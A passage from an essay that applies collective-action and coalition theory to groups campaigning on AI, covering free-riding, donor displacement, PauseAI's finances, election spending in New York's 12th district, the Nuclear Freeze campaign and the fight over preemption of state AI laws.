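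The "large" group in this argument is the one with the most to gain, which may not be the one with the most money. A group that would gain 10 from a campaign can't pay 6 for it if it has only 2. The other groups may then wait for a payment it can't make.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Money from different groups adds up, but the result of some kinds of work depends on only the weakest or the best contribution. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the first case in 1983 with an imaginary island where each citizen builds the sea wall in front of his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so extra height elsewhere is useless. An example of the second case is several batteries firing at one incoming missile, where a single good shot is enough.

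The table applies his three rules to groups that put in efforts of 5, 3 and 1.

| Rule | Result | Campaign task | Who is tempted to hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum: efforts add up | 9 | Getting supporters to write to legislators | Every group, especially those with least to gain |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort decides | 1 | Keeping a joint report secret until its launch | Any group that expects another to be careless |
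| Best shot: the highest effort decides | 5 | Bringing a test case to court | Every group that expects another to bring a good case |

The effect of PauseAI's campaign around the AI summit in India was roughly the sum of its chapters' contributions. Twelve national chapters took part, and da Rui and Fournes report thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. One chapter could have skipped the campaign without much effect on the total. A country's only chapter had less excuse to skip it, since an email from France does little to persuade a German legislator.

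In a weakest-link task, a group that does less than the others spoils the result for itself too, so it can't free-ride on their work. But pessimism can still undermine the task, because a group that expects another to leak the report has little reason to guard its own copy. The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested this in 1990 with a game in which the lowest effort decided everyone's reward. Groups of 14 to 16 students soon settled on the lowest effort, although all of them would have earned more at the highest. Most pairs who stayed together reached the highest. A coalition of three can therefore hope to keep a secret that a coalition of fifteen would probably leak, and the strongest member may do more good by lending its weakest partner a press officer than by improving its own security.

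In a best-shot task, only the strongest effort counts, so groups have a reason to wait. If one group is going to bring an excellent lawsuit, a second group's mediocre one adds nothing, and it is sensible for the second group to stay out. It is still free-riding if it could have helped with the legal fees and didn't. Every group may also wait for someone else to sue, or two groups may pay to bring the same case.

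### Telling free-riding from other reasons for staying out

A group that stays out of a campaign may be free-riding, busy with another part of the work, unsure whether others will join, or opposed to the campaign. Its reaction to two changes helps to distinguish these explanations.

| Reason for staying out | If the campaign cost it nothing | If it knew that the others would contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
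| Free-riding | It would back the campaign | It would still stay out |
| Specialisation | It would back the campaign | It would carry on with its own task |
| Coordination failure | It would back the campaign | It would join |
| Honest disagreement | It would refuse | It would still refuse |

The answers are the same for a group that free-rides and one that specialises, so telling them apart also requires asking whether the campaign would suffer if the group stopped its current work. If the campaign would not suffer, the group isn't specialising in anything useful to the others.

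The test is most useful for groups that share exactly one goal. In July 2026 New York's governor ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centres, as Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports. Suppose a rural charity, a group worried about extinction and a residents' association with high electricity bills all want such a moratorium in another state and agree on nothing else.

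The charity is free-riding if it wants the moratorium, has staff to spare, and leaves the work to the residents because it thinks they will win anyway. It isn't free-riding when it does nothing for a treaty on training AI models, because it doesn't want the treaty. The extinction group never attends a planning hearing but spends its time briefing legislators on the moratorium, so it is specialising. The residents would join a rally of 1,000 but not one of 50, and they stay at home because nobody has told them how many people are coming, which is a coordination failure. If the extinction group decides that a moratorium would only send the data centres abroad, it has an honest disagreement with the other two groups, and the three no longer share a goal.

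A small contribution isn't proof of free-riding either. Each of these groups has other goals to pay for, and group C in the earlier example was doing its share when it paid 1.6 out of 12.

Outsiders can mistake disagreement for free-riding. Advocates of AI safety split in 2026 over a bill in Congress that offered independent audits of the leading AI companies but would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A group that thought the audits weren't worth the restriction on states had good reason not to lobby for the bill, but it would have looked like a free-rider to anyone who only counted lobbyists.

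Groups also have an interest in describing their work as specialised, especially when they ask for money. Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI and other groups can't substitute for each other. That may well be true, but a donor could check it by asking ControlAI whether letters from PauseAI's supporters had ever made a politician more willing to meet ControlAI.

### Competition for donors, members and credit

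In 1980 the sociologists Mayer Zald and John McCarthy described movements much as an economist would describe an industry. Groups with similar aims need the same donors and volunteers, so they compete, and the two expected them to compete harder when money became scarce. They also expected groups to set themselves apart, as firms do with their products. In 2008 Sarah Soule and Brayden King tested these ideas on American peace, women's and environmental organisations. Organisations that faced more competition specialised more in their tactics and goals. But specialising made an organisation less likely to survive, unless a few large organisations dominated the movement.

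Competition for donations and credit can reduce free-riding. Suppose a rally costs a group 6 and is worth only 3 to it as a step towards the shared goal. The group will leave the rally to others. If holding it also brings in 4 in donations, the group gains 1 overall and holds the rally. Donations and credit are selective incentives because they go only to a group that acts. However, they reward work that donors can see, such as a rally that gets into the newspapers, and lending another group a lawyer usually goes unreported.

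The source of the 4 in donations also matters. If it comes from new donors, the movement gains both the rally and the money. If the donors would otherwise have given it to another group, that group loses 4, and the movement has spent 6 on a rally worth 3 to the group that held it. The rally is then a good use of money only if it is worth more than 3 to all the other groups together.

PauseAI's fundraising appeal gives a small example of the competition. One reader commented that he might have considered PauseAI US instead, because it is a registered American charity and his money was in a fund suited to giving to such charities. The development director of PauseAI US replied and offered to speak with him. Another reader pointed out that good work by either organisation reflects well on the other, whatever their legal status. If so, each gets some of the credit for the other's work and has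 slightly less reason to do its own.

Many groups also depend on the same few funders. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes choosing among applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety work. Many good applicants were outgrowing what the fund could support, and he had so little time that he relied heavily on rules of thumb. An applicant whose work is easy to explain probably does well under those conditions. More money may not end the competition. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich employees of AI companies to put large sums into American politics, and says that only a handful of advocacy groups are ready to spend the money and that these groups have "every incentive to guard their turf".

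Groups that oppose AI also compete for members with groups in other movements. Some of Pull the Plug's activists used to give their time to Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, according to Formosa Deportiva. A person can belong to several groups at once but has limited time to divide among them.

### How one donation displaces another

Suppose a group needs $300,000 a year and a foundation has decided to cover whatever other donors don't. If small donors give $50,000, the foundation gives $250,000 instead of $300,000, and the group's budget stays the same. The small donors have in effect given $50,000 to whatever the foundation funds next, which they may like less or may never have heard of.

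If donors care only about the group's total budget, this displacement can be complete. It is often partial because people like to have given the money themselves, a motive the economist James Andreoni called "warm glow". It doesn't occur if no other donor would have filled the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* advises small donors on this basis. It says large funders already cover most of the obvious AI safety work, but some partisan organisations and election candidates can't take certain kinds of institutional money.

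An expected gift can have the same effect. The reader who was considering PauseAI US wanted causes that wouldn't soon be "inundated with Anthropic money". He thought PauseAI US might suit him because its leader, Holly Elmore, is so hostile to working for Anthropic. If many donors reason like him, groups that people expect to become rich could struggle to raise money before the large gifts arrive.

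Da Rui and Fournes list displacement among the ways PauseAI could fail and admit that it is hard to observe. PauseAI's defence is that it tries to bring in money that wouldn't otherwise reach AI safety. That is plausible for the French chapter, which has more than 100 paying members and some staff on its own payroll, but less so for PauseAI's largest funder, the Future of Life Institute, which could have given the same money to another AI group.

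### PauseAI's October deadline

Fournes writes in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* that PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, while the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 alone. If PauseAI spent its money evenly over about three years, the institute spent about 85 times as much a year, though the institute did not spend all of its money on campaigning. Fournes adds that ControlAI's budget is about ten times PauseAI's.

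On these figures, the institute looks like Olson's large member and PauseAI like one of the small ones. But PauseAI is an odd sort of free-rider, since the institute pays it to do work the institute mostly doesn't do itself. Budgets also leave out unpaid labour. Fournes worked full-time for PauseAI for two years without pay, and at a salary of $100,000 a year, his work alone would have been worth a third of all the money PauseAI had received.

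In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI would run out of money in October. They said it needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and continue operating. About $1 million would pay for more organisers, a policy director and new chapters in Asia, and $3.5 million would pay for a much larger staff and PauseAI's first paid advertising. Fournes later reported that a donor had promised enough for roughly two more months, which moved the deadline to December. If that money ran out too, PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers.

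PauseAI did not close in October. Its British branch was still advertising a November march, for instance in the notes to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026), and the march went ahead. The march is weak evidence about the central organisation's finances, because a chapter can raise its own money and a march needs few paid staff.

The surge in volunteers that autumn may have made the shortage worse for a while, since someone has to organise training for new people. Even before the surge, newcomers were arriving faster than PauseAI as a whole could take them in. In late November, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups as very underfunded and called for money to reach them within weeks. Gates once founded such a group and is hardly neutral, but points out that a group short of money may get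 into the habit of not acting, even when it could achieve a lot. It would then look to other groups as if it were free-riding.

### Election money and the NY-12 primary

American election law makes some of these contributions public. A super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising, has to name its donors, but a type of non-profit called a 501(c)(4) doesn't.

Anthropic's $20 million is by far the largest disclosed gift for tighter AI rules. It went to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that passes money to three super PACs. Gage puts the funds of Guardrails Alliance, another committee on the same side, at $742,000, and says money from outside the industry makes up under 2 per cent of the total.

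Anthropic, however, earmarked its $20 million for purposes other than influencing federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. At least $5.5 million that Public First Action had passed to its super PACs therefore came from other donors, whose names are secret. The earmark may still matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic's money pays for polling that Public First Action would have paid for anyway, the group can spend other donors' money on elections instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs.

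The first large test was the congressional primary that Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, lost in 2026. Eight Democrats were competing for the state's 12th district, or NY-12, and the $21.3 million spent for Bores came from four committees:

| Committee | Spent for Bores | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs and Democracy (linked to Public First Action) | $15.0 million | 70% |
| You Can Push Back | $3.4 million | 16% |
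| Dream NYC | $2.5 million | 12% |
| Guardrails Alliance | $0.4 million | 2% |

The largest committee paid most of the cost, much as Olson would predict, but the smaller ones contributed too. Their donors may have hoped that another million or two would decide the race, if they thought it was close.

Bores's side spent $21.3 million, 2.6 times the $8.2 million that the industry spent against him through Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put roughly $10 million into a committee for Lasher, who used to work for him, and gave no reason related to AI. If Bloomberg's money counts as spending against Bores, the ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1. One race can't show that the $21.3 million had no effect, because Bores might have lost by more without it.

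The side that wanted Bores to lose may not have gained much either. Hashim and Irwin report that Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The groups that backed Bores spent $21.3 million trying to beat Lasher, but if he votes that way, they will still get much of what they wanted.

By mid-October the balance of funding had begun to shift. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the latest quarter, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after his staff complained. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations, and a new committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending on the safety side.

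### Two readings of industry money

On one reading, industry donors are the large member of the group in Olson's theory, which pays because it has the most to gain. If an AI company wants to slow down but fears its rivals, it would benefit from a rule that binds them all, and it can afford to campaign for one. Its employees may know more about the danger than most people and have more money to spend on reducing it. The smaller groups then free-ride on a donor that sincerely wants the same thing.

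On the other reading, a company is buying influence over the campaign meant to restrain it. A company that expects regulation has good reason to fund groups that seek mild rules, or rules that hurt its rivals more. It doesn't need to give these groups orders if they are careful not to offend it.

Public First Action's demands don't show whether Anthropic funds it sincerely or to buy influence. The top AI issue on its website is accountability and transparency, which would presumably cost Anthropic much less than a pause. A donor buying influence would be happy with that, but so would a sincere donor who thought Congress would pass nothing stronger. Anthropic has also said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, though it gives up little by saying so. It would be better evidence of sincerity if Anthropic kept funding a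 group that campaigned for a rule that would cost the company a lot of money.

Donors outside the companies may have a similar conflict of interest. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of two major funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, depends heavily on AI. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion in AI shares and gives away 1 per cent of his holdings each year. If a halt cut the value of the shares by 80 per cent, his annual giving would fall from $10 million to $2 million, just when the groups needed money to defend the halt. His giving is some evidence of sincerity, but he also has a reason to prefer milder measures. One commenter on Chen's questions thought the loss might not matter much after a crash in AI companies, because money for safety would be worth much less then. That argument is less convincing after a halt imposed by law, because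 the companies would have a strong reason to seek its repeal.

Pull the Plug is harder to judge, because its organisers say only that its funder is anonymous and works in the AI industry. The funder could be a worried engineer or someone who wants protesters to disrupt a competitor's events. If the organisers named the funder's employer, other groups could check whether Pull the Plug's protests avoid that company.

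## Why groups join coalitions and why coalitions end

Joining a coalition can have drawbacks. For example, a group that marches beside Pull the Plug may have to answer questions about Pull the Plug's anonymous funder. Groups often join anyway. *Social movement coalitions*, a research review by Van Dyke and Amos (2017), reports that scholars have found coalitions in virtually every social movement.

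A merger goes further than a coalition because it replaces two organisations with one, under a single board and budget. A one-day joint event, which sociologists call an event coalition, commits its members to much less. The day after the American election of 2016, student groups at the University of California, Merced, including the campus Bakery Club, protested together against Donald Trump's victory. The club didn't have to agree with the other groups about anything the following week. Groups in a loose network swap news and contacts but make no joint decisions, so no member can complain that another has let it down. Some bodies that call themselves coalitions do little more than collect their members' logos, and by this definition they are networks.

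### The decision to join

A group can set out its decision as a sum:

Net gain from joining = (added chance of success × value of success) + access + resources − staff time − lost autonomy − blurred identity

Access means introductions to politicians, journalists and donors. Lost autonomy means having to clear plans with partners. A group's identity blurs when supporters can no longer tell what it stands for or which victories were its own. The table gives invented figures for a group with five staff that values the law it wants at $2 million.

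| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| One extra percentage point of success × $2 million | +$20,000 |
| Access to legislators whom partners know | +$6,000 |
| Shared polling | +$4,000 |
| Staff time for meetings | −$15,000 |
| Lost autonomy | −$8,000 |
| Blurred identity | −$10,000 |
| Net gain | −$3,000 |

The first line includes only the chance of winning that the group adds by joining. If the coalition has a 30 per cent chance of winning without the group and 31 per cent with it, the group adds one percentage point, and it benefits from the other 30 even if it stays out. Access and polling are selective incentives to join, since only members receive them.

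On these figures the group should stay out, because it would lose $3,000 by joining. But if nine other members also value the law at $2 million each, the extra percentage point is worth $180,000 to them in total. They could let the newcomer skip half the meetings and still benefit from its membership. This would halve its staff cost and turn its loss into a gain of $4,500.

Before joining a coalition, a group can ask which donors it might lose and which of its planned protests its partners would want to stop, even though it can't put an exact dollar figure on the harm of becoming less distinct from them.

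### Five factors that bring groups together

Van Dyke and Amos identify five factors that affect whether a coalition forms: social ties, organisational structure, ideology and identity, the institutional environment, and resources. Most of these can be read as changing what a group stands to gain or lose by joining.

People who already know each other can decide sooner whether to trust each other. Corrigall-Brown and Meyer found that past collaboration and the connections of five activists explained which organisations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the American invasion of Iraq. Groups with no members in common may not notice that they share an interest. Ferree and Roth studied a strike by day-care workers in Berlin that feminist organisations never joined. The feminists were busy with other issues, and none of them had the connections to make the strikers' case. The effect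 of ties is hard to separate from the effect of shared opinions, because activists tend to make friends with people who agree with them.

A group with a clear division of labour can take part in a coalition more easily because it can send a representative to meetings. A group that makes every decision collectively has to take each proposal back to its members, and a coalition with several such groups will move slowly. Organisations that work on many issues also join more readily than those that work on one. Van Dyke found that multi-issue groups helped to bring together broad coalitions on American campuses over 60 years. The coalition against European data centres fits this pattern, as it includes Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth branches.

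Shared ideology helps, but how much of it a coalition needs depends on what the members do together. American campaigners for women's suffrage and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which fought alcohol, didn't work together at first because they disagreed about the proper role of women. They began to cooperate after the suffragists started stressing women's special knowledge and its value in politics. But Haydu found that groups campaigning against adulterated food in the late nineteenth century never agreed on a reason for doing so. Western farmers blamed big business in the East, the temperance union thought impure food led to drinking, and the National Consumers' League wanted women to protect their households. Haydu thinks this variety made the coalition broader. Van Dyke and Amos reconcile the two findings by suggesting that a casual alliance can tolerate differences that would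 break up one whose members meet every week.

The institutional environment includes political openings, threats and the way governments divide their work. In the United States, labour law and environmental protection are separate policy areas, which gives unions and environmentalists fewer occasions to meet. Threats can bring even hostile groups together. In Cleveland, chapters of the National Organization for Women had split along class lines, and a campaign to close local abortion clinics reunited them.

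A threat changes the first line of the sum. Suppose opponents introduce a bill that would do $4 million of damage to the group in the table, and the group's joining would lower the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point. The first line is now worth $40,000, and the group gains $17,000 by joining, although nothing about its partners has changed.

A lack of resources can lead a group to join a coalition or keep it out. Groups join to get what they lack. In one Los Angeles alliance, Korean immigrants brought money and African Americans brought organising experience. But a coalition also takes money and time, so groups that can barely pay their own staff tend to stay out. A poor group may also change what it emphasises to win the support of richer partners. The Ogoni, an indigenous people in Nigeria, wanted autonomy above all, but they talked less about it and more about pollution and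 economic exploitation to win the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International. Something similar could happen to PauseAI, whose largest funder is the Future of Life Institute.

McCammon and Van Dyke compared the published studies in 2010 and found that coalitions often formed when groups had both compatible ideologies and plentiful resources, and that compatible ideology alone was sometimes enough. Most of the studies cover one or a few movements, so they are more useful for learning how a factor can work than for measuring how much it usually matters.

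### Survival and success

The same five factors affect how long a coalition lasts. Heaney and Rojas attributed the end of an American antiwar coalition to the Democrats winning the White House, after which many Democrats stopped protesting because they had seen Republican leaders as the problem. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted ten years, largely because unions lent it staff and equipment. It collapsed as that help declined and its members quarreled. A change in the political agenda can also make groups unwilling to work with partners whose differences they once tolerated. Feminists for Life worked with other feminist groups on equal rights and domestic violence until abortion became a central feminist issue in the 1970s. It then struggled to find partners because it opposed abortion.

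Trust develops only after a coalition has begun work. Van Dyke and Amos describe an interfaith coalition whose grassroots supporters regularly questioned the people who had acted on its behalf. This questioning takes more staff time, but it probably makes the loss of autonomy easier to accept, because members who can question a spokesman have less to fear from letting him speak for them.

There is much less research on whether coalitions succeed. Jones and colleagues compared 14 protest events and found that turnout was higher when one organisation led the planning and the others concentrated on bringing people. Almeida found that campaigns against privatisation and austerity in Latin America did better where activists had built broad coalitions. But a popular cause will attract more partners and also be more likely to win, so broad coalitions may partly reflect support that the campaigns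 already had.

### The Nuclear Freeze, 1980–1987

In seven years, the American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons grew from a short document into a mass movement and then merged with another group. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg circulated her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. According to civilresistance.info's *David S. Meyer*, the campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, bombers and missiles.

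Peace organisations and dozens of local activists set up a small national office, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, to help people who were already organising. The sociologist Robert Kleidman was active in the campaign at local, state and national levels. In *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, Kleidman (1994) counts 1,800 chapters and estimates that they had 45,000 to 72,000 volunteers, or 25 to 40 each. The chapters sponsored local referendums and then resolutions in state legislatures, and won almost all of them.

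Groups could join the US nuclear freeze campaign without giving up much. A church could endorse a single demand, work for a yes vote in its town and carry on with its other work. The national office guided the chapters but didn't direct them, so they kept almost all their autonomy. The campaign's supporters included Quaker, Catholic and black church organisations, doctors, scientists and lawyers. On 12 June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park for the largest political demonstration the country had seen.

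Public attention brought money as well as people. The national office was meant to be a small clearinghouse, but foundations and large donors raised its budget to $1.3 million a year, in 1984 dollars, and its staff to 25. In *Social Movements and Public Policy*, the political scientist David Meyer argues that groups cooperate most easily when an issue is attracting this kind of attention. Meyer (2003) notes that community associations, churches and service organisations became interested in nuclear weapons while attention was growing. When attention fades, he expects groups to emphasise their differences or leave the issue.

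On his account, this happens because every group has two audiences. It impresses politicians most by agreeing with its partners, but it raises money by showing supporters what sets it apart. Meyer and Will Hathaway had examined this problem among Washington's peace lobbies in a chapter of *Coalitions and Political Movements* (1997), edited by Rochon and Meyer. The lobbies presented a common front to Congress but kept separate identities in front of their own members, a solution Meyer and Hathaway called cooperative differentiation. This works as long as there are enough donors for everyone. Van Dyke and Amos, citing Hathaway and Meyer, also say that a coalition can itself drain its members' resources and increase the competition between them.

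In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The resolution wasn't binding, and later that month the House approved money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. A member could therefore vote for both and tell each side he had supported it. *Disarmament Movements in the United States* records that the Reagan administration went on to win a series of close votes on the freeze and on weapons funding.

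After the House vote, the groups needed to agree on a next step but didn't. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* describes a struggle for control between moderates, who wanted polite lobbying for gradual cuts in weapons spending, and grassroots radicals, who wanted a complete change in defence policy. Some radicals broke into secure sites and poured their own blood on weapons. The older pacifist groups had never liked the narrow demand because they saw the arms race as a symptom of a deeper problem. The groups also competed for volunteers, press coverage and politicians' attention. Credit matters a great deal in such a competition, and any of the lobbies could claim the House vote as a victory in its fundraising letters.

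The Freeze grew rapidly in 1982 despite these quarrels, so they can't fully explain why it shrank in 1984. Kretschmer shows that the main divisions had already opened in the early 1980s, during that growth. She cites Maguire's similar finding about the British anti-nuclear movement, where the disagreements were there from the beginning but became visible only when the movement declined.

Other changes fit the timing better. Ronald Reagan won re-election in 1984, which made a freeze look unlikely for another four years. He had also softened his language on arms control, and by 1985 his government was negotiating with the Soviet Union, so the danger seemed less immediate. Both changes shrink the first line of the earlier sum. If the group in the table could add only a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of success, that line would be worth $5,000 and membership would leave the group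 $18,000 worse off. Some critics put more of the blame on the national staff, who they say led weakly after the setbacks and left politicians to speak for the campaign.

In 1987 the Freeze merged with SANE, a peace organisation founded thirty years earlier to oppose nuclear testing. SANE had also declined, but after a success, the test-ban treaty of 1963. It had as many as 175 chapters before the treaty, and a few paid staff and a handful of chapters kept it alive afterwards. The merger ended the two organisations' competition for the same donors, and also their independence. The combined organisation took the name Peace Action in 1993.

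The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a general freeze, so whether the Freeze campaign succeeded depends on whether one credits it with narrower limits on nuclear weapons. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) counts the fights against the MX missile and nuclear testing as part of the campaign's achievement. Cortright ran SANE at the time, so he had a stake in how the campaign was judged, but Congress did limit the number of MX missiles and the United States did stop testing in 1992. The coalition lasted seven years, which may have been long enough to influence both decisions.

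### Why a "no" is easier to agree on

Organisers often believe that more groups will unite against something than behind a shared programme. According to Inside Higher Ed, United for Peace and Justice, a large American coalition against the Iraq war, wanted to focus on ending the war, the one issue on which most organisations could agree. MERIP's *The Peace Movement Plans for the Future* (2003) found that most senior antiwar organisers didn't want to offer an alternative plan for the Middle East. They feared it would dilute the call of "no to war", and coalitions might not have agreed on anything broader.

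The table below illustrates a reason to expect this. It uses invented scores to show how three groups rate proposals against the present law, which is set at zero.

| Group | Bill that overrides state AI laws | Federal licences for AI developers | Age checks for chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction group | −4 | +5 | −1 |
| Civil liberties group | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Parents' group | −5 | +1 | +5 |

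All three groups will fight the bill. Neither of the other proposals is better than the present law for everyone, and the civil liberties group would lose 5 if the two were combined. Groups can work together to block a bill as long as they agree that it is worse than the present law, even if they can't agree on the single alternative they would need to pass one.

Gage says American child-safety groups agree that AI companies should be accountable but disagree about the remedy. Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us want companies to check users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Fight for the Future say this would amount to an identity check for using the internet. Opposition to age verification has crossed political lines. The Center signed a letter against it with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group.

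### The fight over state AI laws

AI companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones, and federal law can override state law, which American lawyers call preemption. In 2025 the US House put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

Opposition to preemption was broad. Gage lists the left-wing senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders alongside the right-wing senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. Two Democratic and two Republican senators sponsored the amendment, and more than 290 state legislators had already opposed preemption. The opponents didn't need to share a reason. Some on the right cared most about protecting children, while others were defending states' rights or distrusted the technology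 companies.

The opposition was less firm than the 99 votes suggest. Two days earlier Marsha Blackburn, one of the amendment's sponsors, had accepted a five-year moratorium with exceptions for laws that protect children and artists. She then withdrew her support, and the moratorium's backers could see they had lost. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it. If Blackburn had kept to the compromise, the vote would probably have been close.

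Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed again. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their laws. An order needs no votes in Congress, so an alliance that could frighten senators had much less power to stop it. A coalition of civil-rights organisations condemned the order in a statement that the Lawyers' Committee (2025) published on 12 December, saying it would weaken states' power to protect people, disproportionately black people and other people of color, from biased and unsafe AI. Bannon's usual concerns are very different, but he took the same position on preemption.

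In September 2026 Gage described the fight as still unfinished. She said the industry's allies had money and access to the White House but kept meeting opposition from both left and right. However, the alliance was easier to divide with an offer than with a threat. The 2026 bill that combined audits of leading AI companies with a three-year limit on state regulation divided advocates of AI safety. In the invented table, audits worth 5 to the extinction group would turn its loss of 4 into a gain of 1, so it would stop opposing the bill. The other two groups might get nothing from the audits and would lose an ally.

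An opponent who wants to break up a blocking coalition should find out which member would settle for the least and what that member wants. The members can make the coalition harder to break up by telling each other early what concessions they would accept. They could also agree not to negotiate separately, though they would have no way to enforce that agreement.

### Coalitions with a positive programme

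Such different people can unite behind a programme as well as in opposition. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute assembled them behind its Pro-Human Declaration, which has 34 principles under five headings, including keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power. Dawn reports that the declaration calls for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Its signatories include Bannon, Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. More than 40 organisations backed it, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*.

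It is surprising that 34 principles didn't put off more groups. If a typical group had a 90 per cent chance of accepting each principle, independently of the others, its chance of accepting all 34 would be about 3 per cent (0.9 to the power of 34). At 99 per cent, the chance rises to 71 per cent. It probably helped that the organisers worded the principles so that few people would object, that they approached groups that were likely to agree, and that signatories put up with a few principles they disliked because signing required little of them.

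*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin 2026), the institute's announcement, says the declaration defines the principles of a growing movement. There is little evidence that the signatories have acted together since. The institute was already running "Protect What's Human", an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states, when it published the declaration, and it could have paid for the advertisements without Bannon or Nader. Their signatures may still be useful to it, for example when a Republican legislator asks whether AI regulation is a left-wing cause.

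The Pro-Human AI Coalition is more of an organisation, with a chief executive, an executive director and more than 50 member organisations on four continents. The Future of Life Institute sits on its steering committee with the Canadian AI institute Mila and three others, including Project Liberty, the businessman Frank McCourt's organisation. The coalition's website lists five areas of work: coordinating policy, designing safer AI systems, bringing together countries other than the United States and China, testing messages, and creating demand for better products. It doesn't list any results. Several of these tasks would be useful to groups that want a pause, but the members also include think tanks such as the Atlantic Council, and people can share the aim of "safe, democratized, and fair" AI without wanting any restraint.

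The London march of February 2026 was much smaller but required more of the people involved. Pause AI UK and Pull the Plug had to agree on a date, a route past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, and a list of speakers. One speaker, Rachael Kent, had won a case against Apple over its App Store prices and hardly mentioned AI. Transformer also reports support from Global Action Plan, an environmental group that coordinated protests against data centres the same weekend. The day ended with an assembly where participants discussed their fears in small groups and were free to disagree.

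Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that the organisations didn't agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Their joint demands left the disagreements unresolved, which an event coalition can do because it doesn't have to last beyond the day. The organisers may have made friendships that will make the next event easier to arrange, but the two groups didn't march together in the autumn.

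In July 2025 more than 90 labour, civil-rights, environmental and consumer organisations launched a People's AI Action Plan, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer groups launch 'People's AI Action Plan' to counter free-for-all development*. They launched it days before the White House was due to publish its own plan, and presented their proposals as a direct counter to it. The AI Now Institute's list of signatories includes Friends of the Earth, Fight for the Future and the Consumer Federation of America. The groups had proposals of their own, but they also had an opponent and a deadline, which may be why so many signed.

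Positive programmes attracted 40, 50 and 90 organisations, and the declaration spanned as wide a political range as the campaign against preemption, so these cases don't support the claim that blocking always attracts more groups. Senators who opposed the moratorium had to vote on a specific text that would have become law, whereas an organisation could endorse the declaration without spending any money or choosing between two bills. Advocates have split when they had to choose a particular remedy, as with age checks or audits.

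Comparing the resources that groups commit would be a fairer test than counting names. Suppose 50 organisations endorse a licensing bill and 50 oppose a preemption bill. If 30 of the preemption bill's opponents assign staff to the fight but only 5 of the licensing bill's supporters do, the opponents have the larger working coalition.

### Whether diverse coalitions win more often

Unlikely allies may help persuade politicians. A legislator learns little when ten environmental groups ask for the same thing, because she could have guessed their views. If a church, a trade union and a business association ask for it together, she has reason to think many of her voters agree. But such a coalition is harder to run, because its members have less in common and so must negotiate more.

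Political scientist Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) examined 50 policy issues in five European countries and found that diverse membership helped lobbying coalitions on issues with high public attention but not on obscure ones. Maraam Dwidar (2022) studied coalitions that commented on draft regulations in the United States and found that agencies were more receptive to those that combined different types of organisation. Neither study was an experiment, so diverse coalitions may have done better partly because their proposals were sensible enough to attract varied support.

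AI now gets plenty of public attention, so Junk's result gives groups some reason to look for unfamiliar partners. But a coalition of opposites may still fail to get a new law passed. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), and existing policy survived on most of them. This tendency favored the defenders of state AI laws, who would win if Congress did nothing. Groups that want a pause on AI development need governments to act, so they would be at a disadvantage even with equally varied allies.

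## Agreeing on a shared message

Groups have to agree on what to ask for before they can press a government for a new law together. They may also try to agree on their reasons and wording, but they often settle on a request without agreeing on either.

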